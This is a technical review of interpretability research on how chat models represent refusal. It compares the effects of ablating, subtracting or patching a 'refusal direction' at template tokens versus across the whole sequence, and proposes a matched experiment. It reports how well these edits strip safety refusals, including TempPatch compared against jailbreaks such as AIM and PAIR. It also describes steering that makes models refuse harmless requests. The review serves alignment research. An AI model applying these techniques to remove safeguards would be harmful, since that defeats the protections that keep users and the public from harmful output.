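Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and addition on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They scored replies of up to 512 tokens in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score is the share that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labels safe.

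For Llama 3 8B, they also compared ablation with subtracting the vector:

| Edit | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |

The loss is higher when the edited model assigns lower probability to the original model's replies to harmless requests. Ablation and subtraction remove refusal about equally well, but subtraction more than doubles the loss, probably because it also shifts the activations on harmless prompts, where the refusal component was already small.

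After ablation, the number of safe replies is higher than the number that contain a refusal phrase, partly because a model can answer a request without producing anything harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round. The edited Llama 3 8B could still recite a refusal sentence when asked to, so ablation doesn't work by blocking the words of a refusal.

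Adding the vector had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction changed general ability little. On most of the standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, average scores fell by less than one percentage point, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. But scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a model's caution may affect how it answers them.

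A system message could still reduce an edited model's compliance with harmful requests. On 159 such requests from HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system message and 22.6% when it had Llama 2's default one, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suggest that ablation disables the model's trained tendency to refuse but leaves its ability to follow instructions intact.

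### Measured in one place, removed everywhere

The refusal direction comes from one template position at one layer, but ablation removes it at every position and layer. In Llama 3 8B, the experimenters edit each token's hidden state twice per layer, once before attention and once between attention and the MLP. For the question about the lights and a 500-token reply, that is about 33,000 edits, fewer than 1% of them at template tokens. Adding the direction also changes the hidden state of every token, but only at one layer.

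Removing the direction at every position edits the model's activations on the request, the template tokens and the generated tokens. Any of these edits, alone or together, might be what reduces refusal, so the result doesn't show that the template tokens are where the direction affects refusal.

The selection procedure doesn't isolate the effect of any one position, because its tests edit every position. If it selects a vector from position −5, that vector worked best among the candidates when removed everywhere. A vector measured at another position may work nearly as well. In Llama 3 8B, the original procedure selected position −5 at layer 12, whereas Siu and colleagues used a different selection method and chose the final template token at layer 11.

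### What complete coverage guarantees

Each layer's attention and MLP terms can both add a component along the refusal direction r̂. Ablating the direction everywhere prevents any part of the model from restoring the removed component, which is an advantage when testing whether the direction matters.

Suppose a harmful prompt has a component of 7 along the refusal direction at the final template token, and a researcher ablates it only at that token and only at layer 12. The component falls to 0. At layer 13, attention to the unedited request tokens adds a new component of 4, which later layers can use.

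With complete coverage, the edit at layer 13 removes the component of 4 along r̂ before the MLP reads it. The edit also runs after every other addition, at every position, so each attention step and each MLP receives a hidden state with no component along r̂. The cached keys and values are computed from these edited states. The edit applies to tokens generated later as well, so they can't bring the component back.

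Addition offers no such guarantee. Layers after the edit can write an opposing component that cancels part of the added vector.

The guarantee covers only r̂. A model can represent the same information along other directions, and complete ablation does not itself remove those components. Later parts of a network also sometimes compensate for a disabled part, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work that found such compensation in several models. For refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a study of "hydra" features, which stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses earlier refusal features.

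Successful ablation doesn't show that r̂ represents only refusal. The direction may also contain some information about harm, so removing it could weaken both signals. Base models don't refuse harmful requests by default, yet Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal directions of four chat models also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding base models. That result is compatible with the low similarity Reblitz-Richardson found between OLMo-3's base and chat directions, because a direction can separate two groups without being the direction along which their means differ.

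### Restricting the layers

Arditi later wrote in an online discussion that the team had ablated everywhere for simplicity, and that a few middle layers could be enough. In one experiment on Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers, Arditi ablated every layer from a starting point to the end, and varied the starting point. Starting earlier than about layer 14 made little difference, and starting after about layer 17 had little effect on refusal. Ablating only layers 14 to 17 was roughly as effective as ablating every layer.

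Another participant tried this on other models from the Qwen and Qwen2.5 series, using a block of consecutive layers centred on the layer the direction came from. Ablating the direction at one to three layers had a minimal effect, and it took seven or more to match ablation at every layer. Four layers were enough in Qwen 1.8B, but that number doesn't seem to be general. The results may differ because of the models or the choice of layers.

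The experiments suggest that the model uses the refusal direction mainly within a limited range of layers. They don't show which token positions matter, because every token was still edited when the layers were restricted. According to the discussion, different template positions can yield useful directions at different layers, so the important range of layers may depend on the position.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that the most effective layers differed between models and between kinds of role-play prompt.

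The participant who tried to replicate the layer result could not induce refusal by adding the direction. Arditi replied that the original addition was fairly extreme because it covered every position, including generated tokens. The participant believed their own edit did the same, and the discussion did not resolve the difference.

### False candidates at the final template token

The final template token is an obvious place to look for a refusal direction, because the model predicts the first word of the reply there. Siu and colleagues found that it can also produce misleading candidates. Their selection method, COSMIC, doesn't examine the words of the reply. It compares hidden states at the first generated token and looks for a candidate that makes two pairs similar:

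- harmless prompts with the candidate added, and unedited harmful prompts
- harmful prompts with the candidate ablated, and unedited harmless prompts

COSMIC adds the two cosine similarities and chooses the candidate with the highest total. It uses only the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity for candidates from the four earlier template positions peaked between layers 25 and 35. For candidates from the final template token, it rose sharply after layer 35. Siu and colleagues attribute this rise to the final token coming immediately before the first generated token. An edit based on the final token can change the late hidden states that COSMIC measures without changing the earlier processing that leads to refusal. Such a candidate scores highly but does not change the model's behaviour.

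Their filter finds the layer with the highest similarity at each of the four earlier positions and takes the median of those four layers. It does this separately for ablation and addition, and discards a final-token candidate if its layer is later than both medians. For example, if the peaks for ablation were at layers 27, 29, 31 and 34, the median would be 30. If the median for addition were 32, the filter would keep a final-token candidate from layer 31 but discard one from layer 40.

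The filter assumes that the four earlier positions show where refusal develops. That is plausible given the evidence that the signal builds up before the final token, but the filter could discard a real effect that appears only late and only at the last position.

Complete ablation also depends on finding a good vector. In Gemma 2 27B, the original procedure found no acceptable candidate, and ablating the one that COSMIC selected produced no harmful replies to 512 harmful requests. An affine edit produced harmful replies to 53% of them. This edit sets the component along r̂ to the average for harmless prompts instead of zero, and it is applied at only one layer. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, that average is 1.8, so the harmful state (5, 5) would move to (1.88, 0.84) rather than (0.8, −0.6). But Siu and colleagues also write that the affine edit could not remove refusal in Gemma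 2 27B, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% result.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction can be enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests. Other directions might work just as well, and removing this one might not affect some kinds of refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions by training vectors to have the effects that the selection tests measure. They found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone consists of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights. Ablating a direction in a cone suppresses refusal, though less reliably as the cone's number of dimensions grows.

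Ablating their trained vectors also did less damage to other abilities. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without an edit, 52.8 after ablating the difference-in-means direction, and 56.7 after ablating a trained one. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues measured may therefore come from an imprecise vector rather than from the loss of refusal.

Ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. The component along the second direction is unchanged at that point, but later layers compute from the altered hidden state. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Ablating one direction at every position could therefore suppress several, which may be why ablating a single direction works so well even if refusal involves more than one.

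They then trained directions that have little effect on one another throughout the network. Ablating each one suppressed some refusals, and ablating more of them together suppressed more. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. However, every direction was trained on the same target replies, which may have limited how much the directions differed.

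*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) also found that removing several closely related directions suppressed refusal more than removing one.

The choice of prompts matters too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks a model can't perform. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The experimenters ablated each direction at every layer and counted how many previously refused prompts from a shared test set the model no longer refused:

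| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| All eleven kinds mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The direction in the last row is still a single vector, but it works much better because its prompts cover all eleven kinds of refusal. This suggests that the different refusals share a large component that is poorly estimated from a narrow set of prompts. The low figures for core safety refusals are puzzling because the same paper reports that ablating this direction nearly eliminated refusals of safety-related prompts and left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the other kinds. Those results imply a much larger effect than the 1.8% to 14.1% in the table.

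*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that some kinds of refusal can change separately. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off 250 internal features associated with harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%. Refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, stayed at 100%. Switching off the features associated with those questions reduced refusals of them to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Most of the change in responses to questions about the model was from formal refusals to vaguer deflections. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

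Young (2026) argues in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that a model can have several refusal directions even when an experimenter needs to remove only one. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder.

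## Editing only the template tokens

Ablating a refusal direction at every position suppresses refusal but doesn't show which positions matter. A few experiments have edited far fewer tokens: a single template token, all the template tokens, or only the user's text. Some aimed to make a model refuse harmless requests, others to make it answer harmful ones. These aims need separate evidence because, if a model has several routes to refusal, activating one may be enough to induce refusal, but removing refusal requires blocking them all.

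### Inducing refusal at one token

The first of these experiments, from 2023, is the patching experiment on Llama 2 7B described earlier, which used requests that differ only in the object the user wants to make. The experimenters padded the shorter prompts on the left so that the object and the template tokens lined up, then patched one layer and position at a time from a harmful run into a harmless one. On their scale, 1 means the patch fully reproduced the refusal signal of a harmful request.

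Patching had strong effects in three regions. Two were expected, because patching the object's token in early layers swaps the object itself, and patching the last token in late layers swaps the model's prediction directly. The third, less expected region was layers 5 to 15 at the first template token, the opening square bracket of Llama 2's closing marker. The bracket is the same in every prompt, and the model doesn't predict the reply there, so patching it can matter only if it holds information about the request that later tokens use.

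The experimenters then patched the bracket at layer 9 and let Llama 2 write a full reply to a request for a pie recipe. The model refused and warned that making a pie "without proper training and equipment can be dangerous". The reply was still about pies, so the patch had transferred a signal that causes refusal but not the topic of the harmful request.

The experimenters concluded that Llama 2 represents a task separately from its harmfulness, and that the patch had changed only the harmfulness. The reply describes pie-making as dangerous, but a model that has already begun with "I cannot" has to continue with some reason, and it might make up a danger even if the patch carried only a signal to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task could distinguish the two possibilities by asking the model, with the bracket patched, whether making a pie could cause harm. A harmfulness signal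 should change the answer to "Certainly", while a pure refusal signal should leave it at "No".

The result isn't unique to Llama 2, whose template tokens are ordinary text. Leong and colleagues also copied single hidden states from harmful runs into harmless ones, so their experiment tested how refusal is induced. These patches worked best before the final template token. They plotted results for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which use control tokens, but they used the internal compliance measure and didn't check whether the single patches changed the replies.

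### The six refusal heads

A hidden state at layer 9 combines the output of all earlier layers, so the 2023 experimenters looked for the source of the signal. At the bracket, most of it came from attention in layers 5 to 10. The experimenters patched each of Llama 2 7B's 192 heads in those layers separately and kept the six that scored above 0.005. That threshold is low if a score of 1 means full refusal, as it does for the hidden-state patches, so some of these heads may have little effect on their own.

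Patching all six heads together at the bracket had a partial effect. Llama 2 offered to help with the pie, but added that it could not provide a recipe containing illegal ingredients. When the experimenters doubled the heads' contributions, the model refused explicitly, but still gave some general baking tips. With the same doubling, it also declined to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being", and refused requests about a fishing rod, a quilt and a website.

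So the six heads can induce refusal, but the clear refusals came when the heads were amplified to twice their natural strength. Preliminary tests with other prompt formats gave similar results, and four of the heads appeared in every format.

The experimenters also reduced the heads' signal to one vector. For each head, they subtracted its mean output on harmless requests from its mean output on harmful ones. The six differences pointed in similar directions, so the experimenters averaged them and added the result to the bracket's hidden state in layers 5 to 10. Llama 2 then refused a request for a smoothie recipe. Because the vector is an average over many requests, it carries little information about any one request's topic, which makes this test cleaner than patching in that respect.

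### Removing refusal at the same token

Subtracting the averaged vector at the bracket, again in layers 5 to 10, had the opposite effect. Llama 2 began to comply with a harmful request in the one example that the experimenters printed, but we can't tell from a single example how often this happens.

Resetting or ablating the six heads on harmful requests did not stop the model from refusing, so the heads aren't necessary for refusal, although they are sufficient for it, at least when doubled.

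An example with invented numbers shows how all these results can hold at once. Suppose Llama 2 refuses when the total refusal signal exceeds 5. On a harmful request, the six heads supply 4 and everything else supplies 7. On a harmless request, both supply 0.

| Request | Edit | Signal from the six heads | Signal from elsewhere | Added by the edit | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
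| Harmless | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Harmless | patch the six heads | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | not quite |
| Harmless | patch the six heads, doubled | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| Harmful | none | 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 | yes |
| Harmful | reset the six heads | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | yes |
| Harmful | subtract the direction | 4 | 7 | −8 | 3 | no |

The signal from elsewhere could come from other heads at the bracket, from MLPs or from other tokens. Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 also suggest that refusal has many contributors. The 2023 experimenters chose the six heads by ranking how well each head raised the refusal signal on harmless requests, a method that would not necessarily find every head that supports refusal on harmful ones.

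In the table, subtraction works because it removes more than the six heads supply. It's unclear whether the real edit did, because the written account gives no multiplier for the vector. Subtracting the unscaled vector in six layers would remove about as much in total as the six heads write, since six times the average of six vectors is their sum. That should be roughly the same as resetting the heads, which failed. The experimenters may have used a larger multiplier, or the printed request may have already been close to the threshold. Measuring the refusal rate over many requests, at several strengths, would settle this.

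### Editing the request and leaving the template alone

If refusal depended only on what happens at the template tokens, an edit restricted to the user's text might have little effect. Zhao and colleagues report two results from such edits that appear to conflict.

The first is the steering experiment described earlier, in which adding the refusal direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 100% of harmless requests. All the edits were in the user's text, although the direction came from the final template token.

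The second comes from the reply-inversion task in Qwen2. When the experimenters added or subtracted the refusal direction only at the tokens before the question about harm, the answers hardly changed at any layer, so they edited all input tokens in their main experiment. They suggest that a model may process refusal only after it reaches certain tokens, especially the template tokens.

That explanation is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it, because extending the edit to all input tokens adds both the template tokens and the words of the question about harm. Either could have made the difference. Zhao and colleagues didn't report an edit at the template tokens alone, which would have separated the two effects.

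The tasks also differ in ways that could explain the conflict. In the ordinary task, the template tokens come directly after the edited text, and any refusal phrase counts as a success. In the reply-inversion task, an unedited question separates the edited text from the template tokens, and the model only chooses between "Certainly" and "No". The edit could still have made the model more inclined to refuse the original instruction without affecting its answer to the question. Because the tasks and models differ, the Qwen2 result doesn't show that instruction-only edits are generally ineffective. The Llama 3 result shows that they can induce refusal very reliably. Neither experiment tested whether an instruction-only edit can remove refusal of a harmful request.

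### Replacing template values throughout the reply

TempPatch, a method from Leong and colleagues, is the largest test of removing refusal through the template tokens. In a chosen share of the attention heads, it replaces the cached values at every template position with values from another run. It repeats this for each token the model generates in its reply and changes nothing at other positions.

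The first version of the paper is inconsistent about which run supplies the values. The main text and the opening of the appendix name the harmful run, but a later sentence in the appendix names the harmless one. The revised version names the harmless run throughout. That must be the intended meaning, because values from the harmful request's own run would leave the model unchanged.

A simplified attention head, in which each value is a single number, shows what the replacement does. The head puts a weight of 0.5 on the request, 0.4 on the template tokens and 0.1 on tokens with a value of 0. On a harmful request, the values are 6 at the request and 10 at the template, so the head's output is 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. If the harmless run has a value of 1 at the template, the output after patching is 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The request still contributes 3. The cached keys don't change either,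 so the model still computes its attention weights using keys from the harmful run.

Leong and colleagues reused the ranking of heads from their earlier patching experiment. For each model, they tried patching between 10% and 90% of the heads and kept the share that produced the most compliance on requests from JailbreakBench. They then tested that share on separate requests from HarmBench, allowing replies of up to 512 tokens, and used an automatic classifier to count how often the model complied. Testing on separate requests is a good precaution, since tuning the share for each model could otherwise have inflated the results.

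They compared TempPatch with no attack and with three kinds of jailbreak: AIM, a fixed prompt that assigns the model a persona; PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request repeatedly; and AmpleGCG, a model that generates suffixes. They plotted the success rates for all six models as bars without numbers. For two models, they gave the rates of the three jailbreaks in a separate table:

| Condition | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
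|---|---|---|
| AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 29.6% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 56.6% |
| TempPatch | shown only as a bar | shown only as a bar, notably higher than the jailbreaks |

Leong and colleagues report that TempPatch matched or exceeded the specialized jailbreaks overall and did notably better in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Its success rate in Llama 3 8B should therefore be well above 56.6%. This result is the best evidence that changing only the information a model gets from the template tokens can remove refusal, and it covers far more requests than the single example from 2023.

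The comparison with jailbreaks is less informative than it seems, because jailbreaks change only the text of a prompt, whereas TempPatch needs access to the model's internal values. A fairer comparison would be to patch the values of the request tokens in the same heads during generation and count compliance in the same way. Leong and colleagues compared the template and request tokens only before generation, using their internal measure. Another useful test would be to patch in template values from a different harmful request. If that reduced refusal, part of TempPatch's effect would come from disrupting the model rather than from the harmless content.

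The patch seems to carry more than information about refusal. Several replies from Llama 3 8B contained material unrelated to the request. One opened with "A simple math problem!" and then returned to the harmful topic. The phrase presumably came from the harmless request that supplied the values. In the 2023 experiment, the patched reply stayed on the topic of pies, but that patch changed only one token at one layer. TempPatch changes every template token, including the final one, in heads throughout the model. Those tokens may encode a plan for the opening words of the reply as well as a signal about refusal.

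TempPatch replaces value vectors only at the template positions, but the edit affects the whole response because every generated token attends to the replaced values. It replaces whole vectors rather than ablating a refusal direction.

### Strength depends on position

When an edit adds a vector, a single fixed strength can favour some positions over others, as noted earlier. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* measured the limits at four sets of positions, using vectors for 100 general concepts, such as the syntax of C and C++. Each vector was a difference in means between hidden states with and without the concept. The experimenters raised the strength until most replies became corrupted or incoherent, and took the smallest factor at which this happened as the maximum:

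| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

If a prompt uses a chat template, its last token is the final template token. Editing only the last prompt token tolerated a factor 10 to 16 times as large as editing all prompt tokens did, and about 17 to 27 times as large as editing all tokens did. Comparing these edits at a fixed factor of 3 would therefore test the all-token edit at its limit, but the last-token edit at only 4% to 6% of its range.

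The number of edited tokens alone doesn't explain the maximums. Replies in these experiments had up to 32 tokens, yet the maximum for editing all generated tokens equals the maximum for editing a single prompt token. Dividing a fixed total amount of steering equally among the edited tokens wouldn't make the sites comparable either.

These factors mark the point where replies break down, and two edits at their maximums may differ in how strongly they affect the target concept. The experiments also weren't about refusal, and the experimenters discarded refusals when collecting training examples. The closest evidence on how an edit's strength affects refusal comes from the six heads, where doubling their contribution turned a warning into an explicit refusal.

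Ablation avoids part of this problem because it has no factor to choose. But ablating at one layer is a much smaller edit than ablating at every layer, so a fair comparison has to use the same layers.

### The final token and the one before it

A template-only edit also requires choosing among the template tokens. A result from another task suggests that the final token may not be the best choice, even though it seems the natural one. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions and tend to put the correct answer in a particular position. Llama 3 models, for example, often put it at A.

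The hidden states of a question's text predicted where the correct answer would go before the model had written the options. In most of the models, the later tokens of the question were the most predictive, and the final one in particular. Tang and colleagues then took 200 questions from Llama-3.2-3B whose correct answer was A and steered the model towards B, editing one token at one layer. They tried two kinds of vector, the difference in means between B and A questions and the direction that a trained classifier used to tell them apart:

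| Edited token | Difference in means | Classifier direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second to last | best in layers 11 to 15, moving over 22% of answers at layer 13 | fairly stable across layers |
| Last | varied, with no clear trend across layers | best in layers 1 and 2, moving about 16% to 17% of answers |

Refusal was easiest to read from the final token, but editing the token before it worked better. A strong refusal signal at a template token therefore doesn't guarantee that editing that token will work well.

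Tang and colleagues suggest that a vector measured at the final token of a question is less informative because that token is usually a question mark, whose hidden state varies little in meaning between questions. This is hard to reconcile fully with their finding that answer position is easiest to predict at the final token. The experiment also applied each vector at the same token it was extracted from, so the poor results at the final token could come from a bad vector or from a bad place to apply it. Applying the second-to-last token's vector at the final token, and the reverse, would show which.

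This experiment involves no template tokens, and its final token is punctuation that the model wrote, so the ranking may not carry over to refusal. Still, several findings about refusal are consistent with it. Editing the first template token worked in Llama 2, Leong and colleagues found the strongest effects before the final template token, and Siu and colleagues found that vectors from the final template token can score well without changing behaviour. Testing only the final template token could therefore miss the most effective template-only edit.

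### The experiments side by side

| Aim | Experiment | Model | Edited tokens | Layers | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce | 2023, patch a hidden state | Llama 2 7B | first template token | 9 | full replacement | refused a pie recipe in a printed reply |
| Induce | 2023, patch six heads | Llama 2 7B | first template token | 5 to 10 | natural, then doubled | warning at natural strength, explicit refusals when doubled |
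| Induce | 2023, add a direction | Llama 2 7B | first template token | 5 to 10 | multiplier not given | refused a smoothie recipe in a printed reply |
| Induce | Leong and colleagues, patch a hidden state | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B | one template token at a time | one at a time | full replacement | strongest effect on the internal measure before the final token, in middle layers |
| Induce | Zhao and colleagues, add the refusal direction | Llama 3 8B | all instruction tokens | one at a time | full difference in means | up to 100% refusals |
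| Change an answer about harm | Zhao and colleagues, add or subtract the refusal direction | Qwen2 7B | tokens before the question about harm | one at a time | full difference in means | almost no change |
| Remove | 2023, subtract a direction | Llama 2 7B | first template token | 5 to 10 | multiplier not given | complied in one printed example |
| Remove | 2023, reset or ablate six heads | Llama 2 7B | not applicable, edits to heads | 5 to 10 | full | still refused |
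| Remove | Leong and colleagues, TempPatch | six models | all template tokens, read by every reply token | heads throughout the model | full replacement in 10% to 90% of heads | compliance comparable to or above three jailbreaks |

The evidence for inducing refusal by editing a template token comes mostly from a handful of printed replies and an internal measure. A larger test covers removing refusal, but it replaces entire values and doesn't isolate a refusal direction.

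### A matched comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared ablating a refusal direction at the template tokens alone with ablating the same direction at every token, using the same layers and strength. The closest comparison is on Llama 2 7B, which was used in both the 2023 experiments and the later work of Arditi and colleagues. The 2023 experiments subtracted a direction from the hidden states of one token in six layers and reported one printed reply. Arditi and colleagues ablated a different direction at every token and layer and reported refusal rates over 100 requests. Any of these differences could account for a difference in the results.

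A matched experiment would use the same direction to compare editing only the template tokens with editing every position. Llama 3 8B would be a suitable model, since it has five template tokens and a well-tested vector from the end-of-turn marker at layer 12. However, the standard procedure selected that vector by ablating candidates at every position, so it may favour sequence-wide edits. To correct for this, the experimenter could select a second vector by ablating candidates only at template tokens, then test each vector with both edits.

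The edited layers would also stay the same across conditions. One round could edit all 32 layers, and another could edit a block of about seven or more around the extraction layer, given the earlier finding that shorter blocks often have little effect.

The experimenter would then vary the positions. The tokens form three groups: those up to the last instruction token, the template tokens and the generated tokens. Editing or not editing each group gives eight conditions. For a prompt as long as the question about the lights and a 500-token reply, they are:

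| Condition | Up to the last instruction token | Template tokens | Generated tokens | Positions edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | no | no | no | 0 |
| Template-only | no | yes | no | 5 |
| Request-only | yes | no | no | 15 |
| Whole prompt | yes | yes | no | 20 |
| Reply-only | no | no | yes | 500 |
| Template and reply | no | yes | yes | 505 |
| All except the template | yes | no | yes | 515 |
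| Sequence-wide | yes | yes | yes | 520 |

The template-only condition tests whether editing the template tokens is enough to remove refusal, and the condition that edits everything except the template tests whether editing them is necessary. Suppose the unedited model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the sequence-wide edit lowers this to 1%. If the template-only edit gives 5% and the edit to everything else gives 90%, the template tokens account for nearly all of the effect. If both give about 5%, editing either set of positions is enough. If both give 90%, removing refusal requires editing both sets together.

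The reply-only condition also checks the code. The model predicts the first token of the reply at the final template token, before any generated token exists, so editing only the reply can't change that prediction. If the prediction changes, the code is editing the wrong positions. This mistake is easy to make because the model processes one new token at a time once the prompt is in the key-value cache. A program that edits "the last position" at each step will therefore edit every generated token as well as the final template token.

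Experimenters should measure refusal both at the first token and over the whole reply, because a template-only edit might prevent a refusal at the start but the model might still refuse a few sentences later. They would also record the loss on replies to harmless requests, to check that an edit hasn't simply damaged the model. The comparison requires only a label for each harmful reply, so they need not publish or keep the replies.

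Two controls would help interpret a strong template-only effect. Ablating the direction at five random request tokens would show whether ablating any five tokens has the same effect. Ablating an unrelated direction at the template tokens, such as the difference between cooking and travel requests, would show whether disturbing those tokens is enough to disrupt refusal.

A parallel experiment should use activation addition to induce refusal of harmless requests. The strength can't be the same at every site, for the reasons above, so the experimenter would raise it separately at each one and plot the refusal rate against the share of replies that remain coherent. The sites could then be compared at the same share of coherent replies, say 95%. The experimenter should also try each template token separately, including the second to last.

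The number of requests limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. With a refusal rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 requests and about 5 for 400. Using the same requests in every condition would reduce the uncertainty further, because the experimenter could count how many individual requests change from refusal to compliance.

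## How an edit at the template carries into the response

A template-only edit ends before the model writes its first word, so it can affect the rest of the reply only through the edited tokens' influence on later ones. For example, a harmful request with as many tokens as the question about the lights would end at position 15, with the template tokens at positions 16 to 20. A researcher could ablate the refusal direction r̂ at those five positions, at every layer, and edit nothing else.

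### Two routes into the reply

The edit directly affects the first word of the reply, because the model predicts that word from the last hidden state at position 20, which no longer has a component along r̂. Position 20 has attended to positions 16 to 19, which the researcher edited too.

The chosen word then becomes position 21, where no edit applies. From here on, the edit can influence the reply in two ways. First, position 21 and every later position attend to cached keys and values that the model computed from the edited template tokens. Second, the model continues from the words already in the reply, so if the edit changed the first word from "I" to "Sure", the model has to continue a reply that begins with "Sure".

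*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes such an edit as spreading vertically, through the layers above it, and horizontally, into later tokens. How far it spreads horizontally depends on the layer edited. Editing the output of layer 12 alone changes the cached keys and values from layer 13 upwards, but not those of layers 1 to 12. Editing the output of the last layer changes nothing in the cache, because no further layer computes keys and values from it. A last-layer edit at the final template token can therefore directly change only the first token of the response, and can affect later tokens only through that first token.

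### How refusal can return

Every generated token can still attend to the unedited request, and some attention heads may use information from it to write a component along r̂ at the new position.

The template tokens can also contribute, because they may still hold information about harm in directions other than r̂. An MLP at a generated position could turn that information back into a refusal signal. Later tokens can then read this signal from the cache, and it may build up over several words.

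A template-only edit would remove most of the refusal signal that generated tokens receive if those tokens rely on the template as much as the final template token did in Leong and colleagues' patching experiment. TempPatch works over whole replies, which suggests that the other routes are often too weak to restore refusal, but TempPatch replaces much more than one direction.

### When template-only and sequence-wide ablation agree

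A sequence-wide ablation at the same layers also leaves the template tokens with no component along r̂. For the first word, it differs from the template-only edit only because it also edits positions 1 to 15, which changes the keys and values that the template tokens attend to there. (Edits to generated tokens come too late to affect the first word.) The model's predictions for the first word are therefore the same under both edits if those earlier positions have no component along r̂ before the edit, and nearly the same if the component is small or the model makes little use of it.

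Zhao and colleagues' clustering results make a small component plausible, but their edits to the user's text in Llama 3 show that later processing can use a larger one.

The template-only edit lets a component along r̂ return at each generated position, while the sequence-wide edit removes it there. If the model always picks the most probable token, the two edits produce identical replies only when the returning component never changes that choice. Once one token differs, the two runs continue from different texts and can diverge further.

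A researcher who counts refusals can accept looser agreement. Two replies may differ in wording and still both comply, as long as the returning component stays too weak to trigger a refusal.

### A toy example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generated token places 0.5 of its attention on the template, 0.3 on the instruction and 0.2 on earlier output. The refusal components at those positions are 4, 1 and 2, and the model refuses when their attention-weighted sum exceeds 1.

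| Instruction component | Edit | From the template | From the instruction | From earlier output | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 2.7 | yes |
| 1 | template zeroed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | no |
| 4 | none | 2.0 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | yes |
| 4 | template zeroed | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | yes |

Zeroing the template removes 2.0 from the total in both cases, but this is enough only when the instruction contributes little. Ablating the whole sequence would bring the total to 0 in both.

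The edit may also change the earlier output. If the reply then opens without any sign of refusal, the component there might be 0 instead of 2. The totals with the template zeroed would be 0.3 and 1.2, so the model would still refuse in the second case.

Later in a long reply, the attention weights might be 0.1 for the template, 0.2 for the instruction and 0.7 for earlier output. If the template's component is zeroed and the instruction's is 1, the total is 1.6 when the earlier output has a component of 2, and 0.2 when it has none. At that point, the earlier output matters more than the template.

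The example also shows why results from activation addition don't carry over to ablation. With an instruction component of 4, the template's component would have to be below −1.2 to bring the total under the threshold. Subtracting a large enough vector can achieve that, but ablation can only reduce the template's component to zero, so it can't offset signals from elsewhere.

In a real model, editing the template changes its keys, and therefore the attention weights that the example holds fixed. Many heads also attend to different tokens at once, and the MLPs add their own contributions.

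### How much the opening words decide

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much safety training had changed a model's predictions at each point in a reply. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and ran the same text through chat models and their base models. At each token of the answer, they computed the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and its base model's. For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

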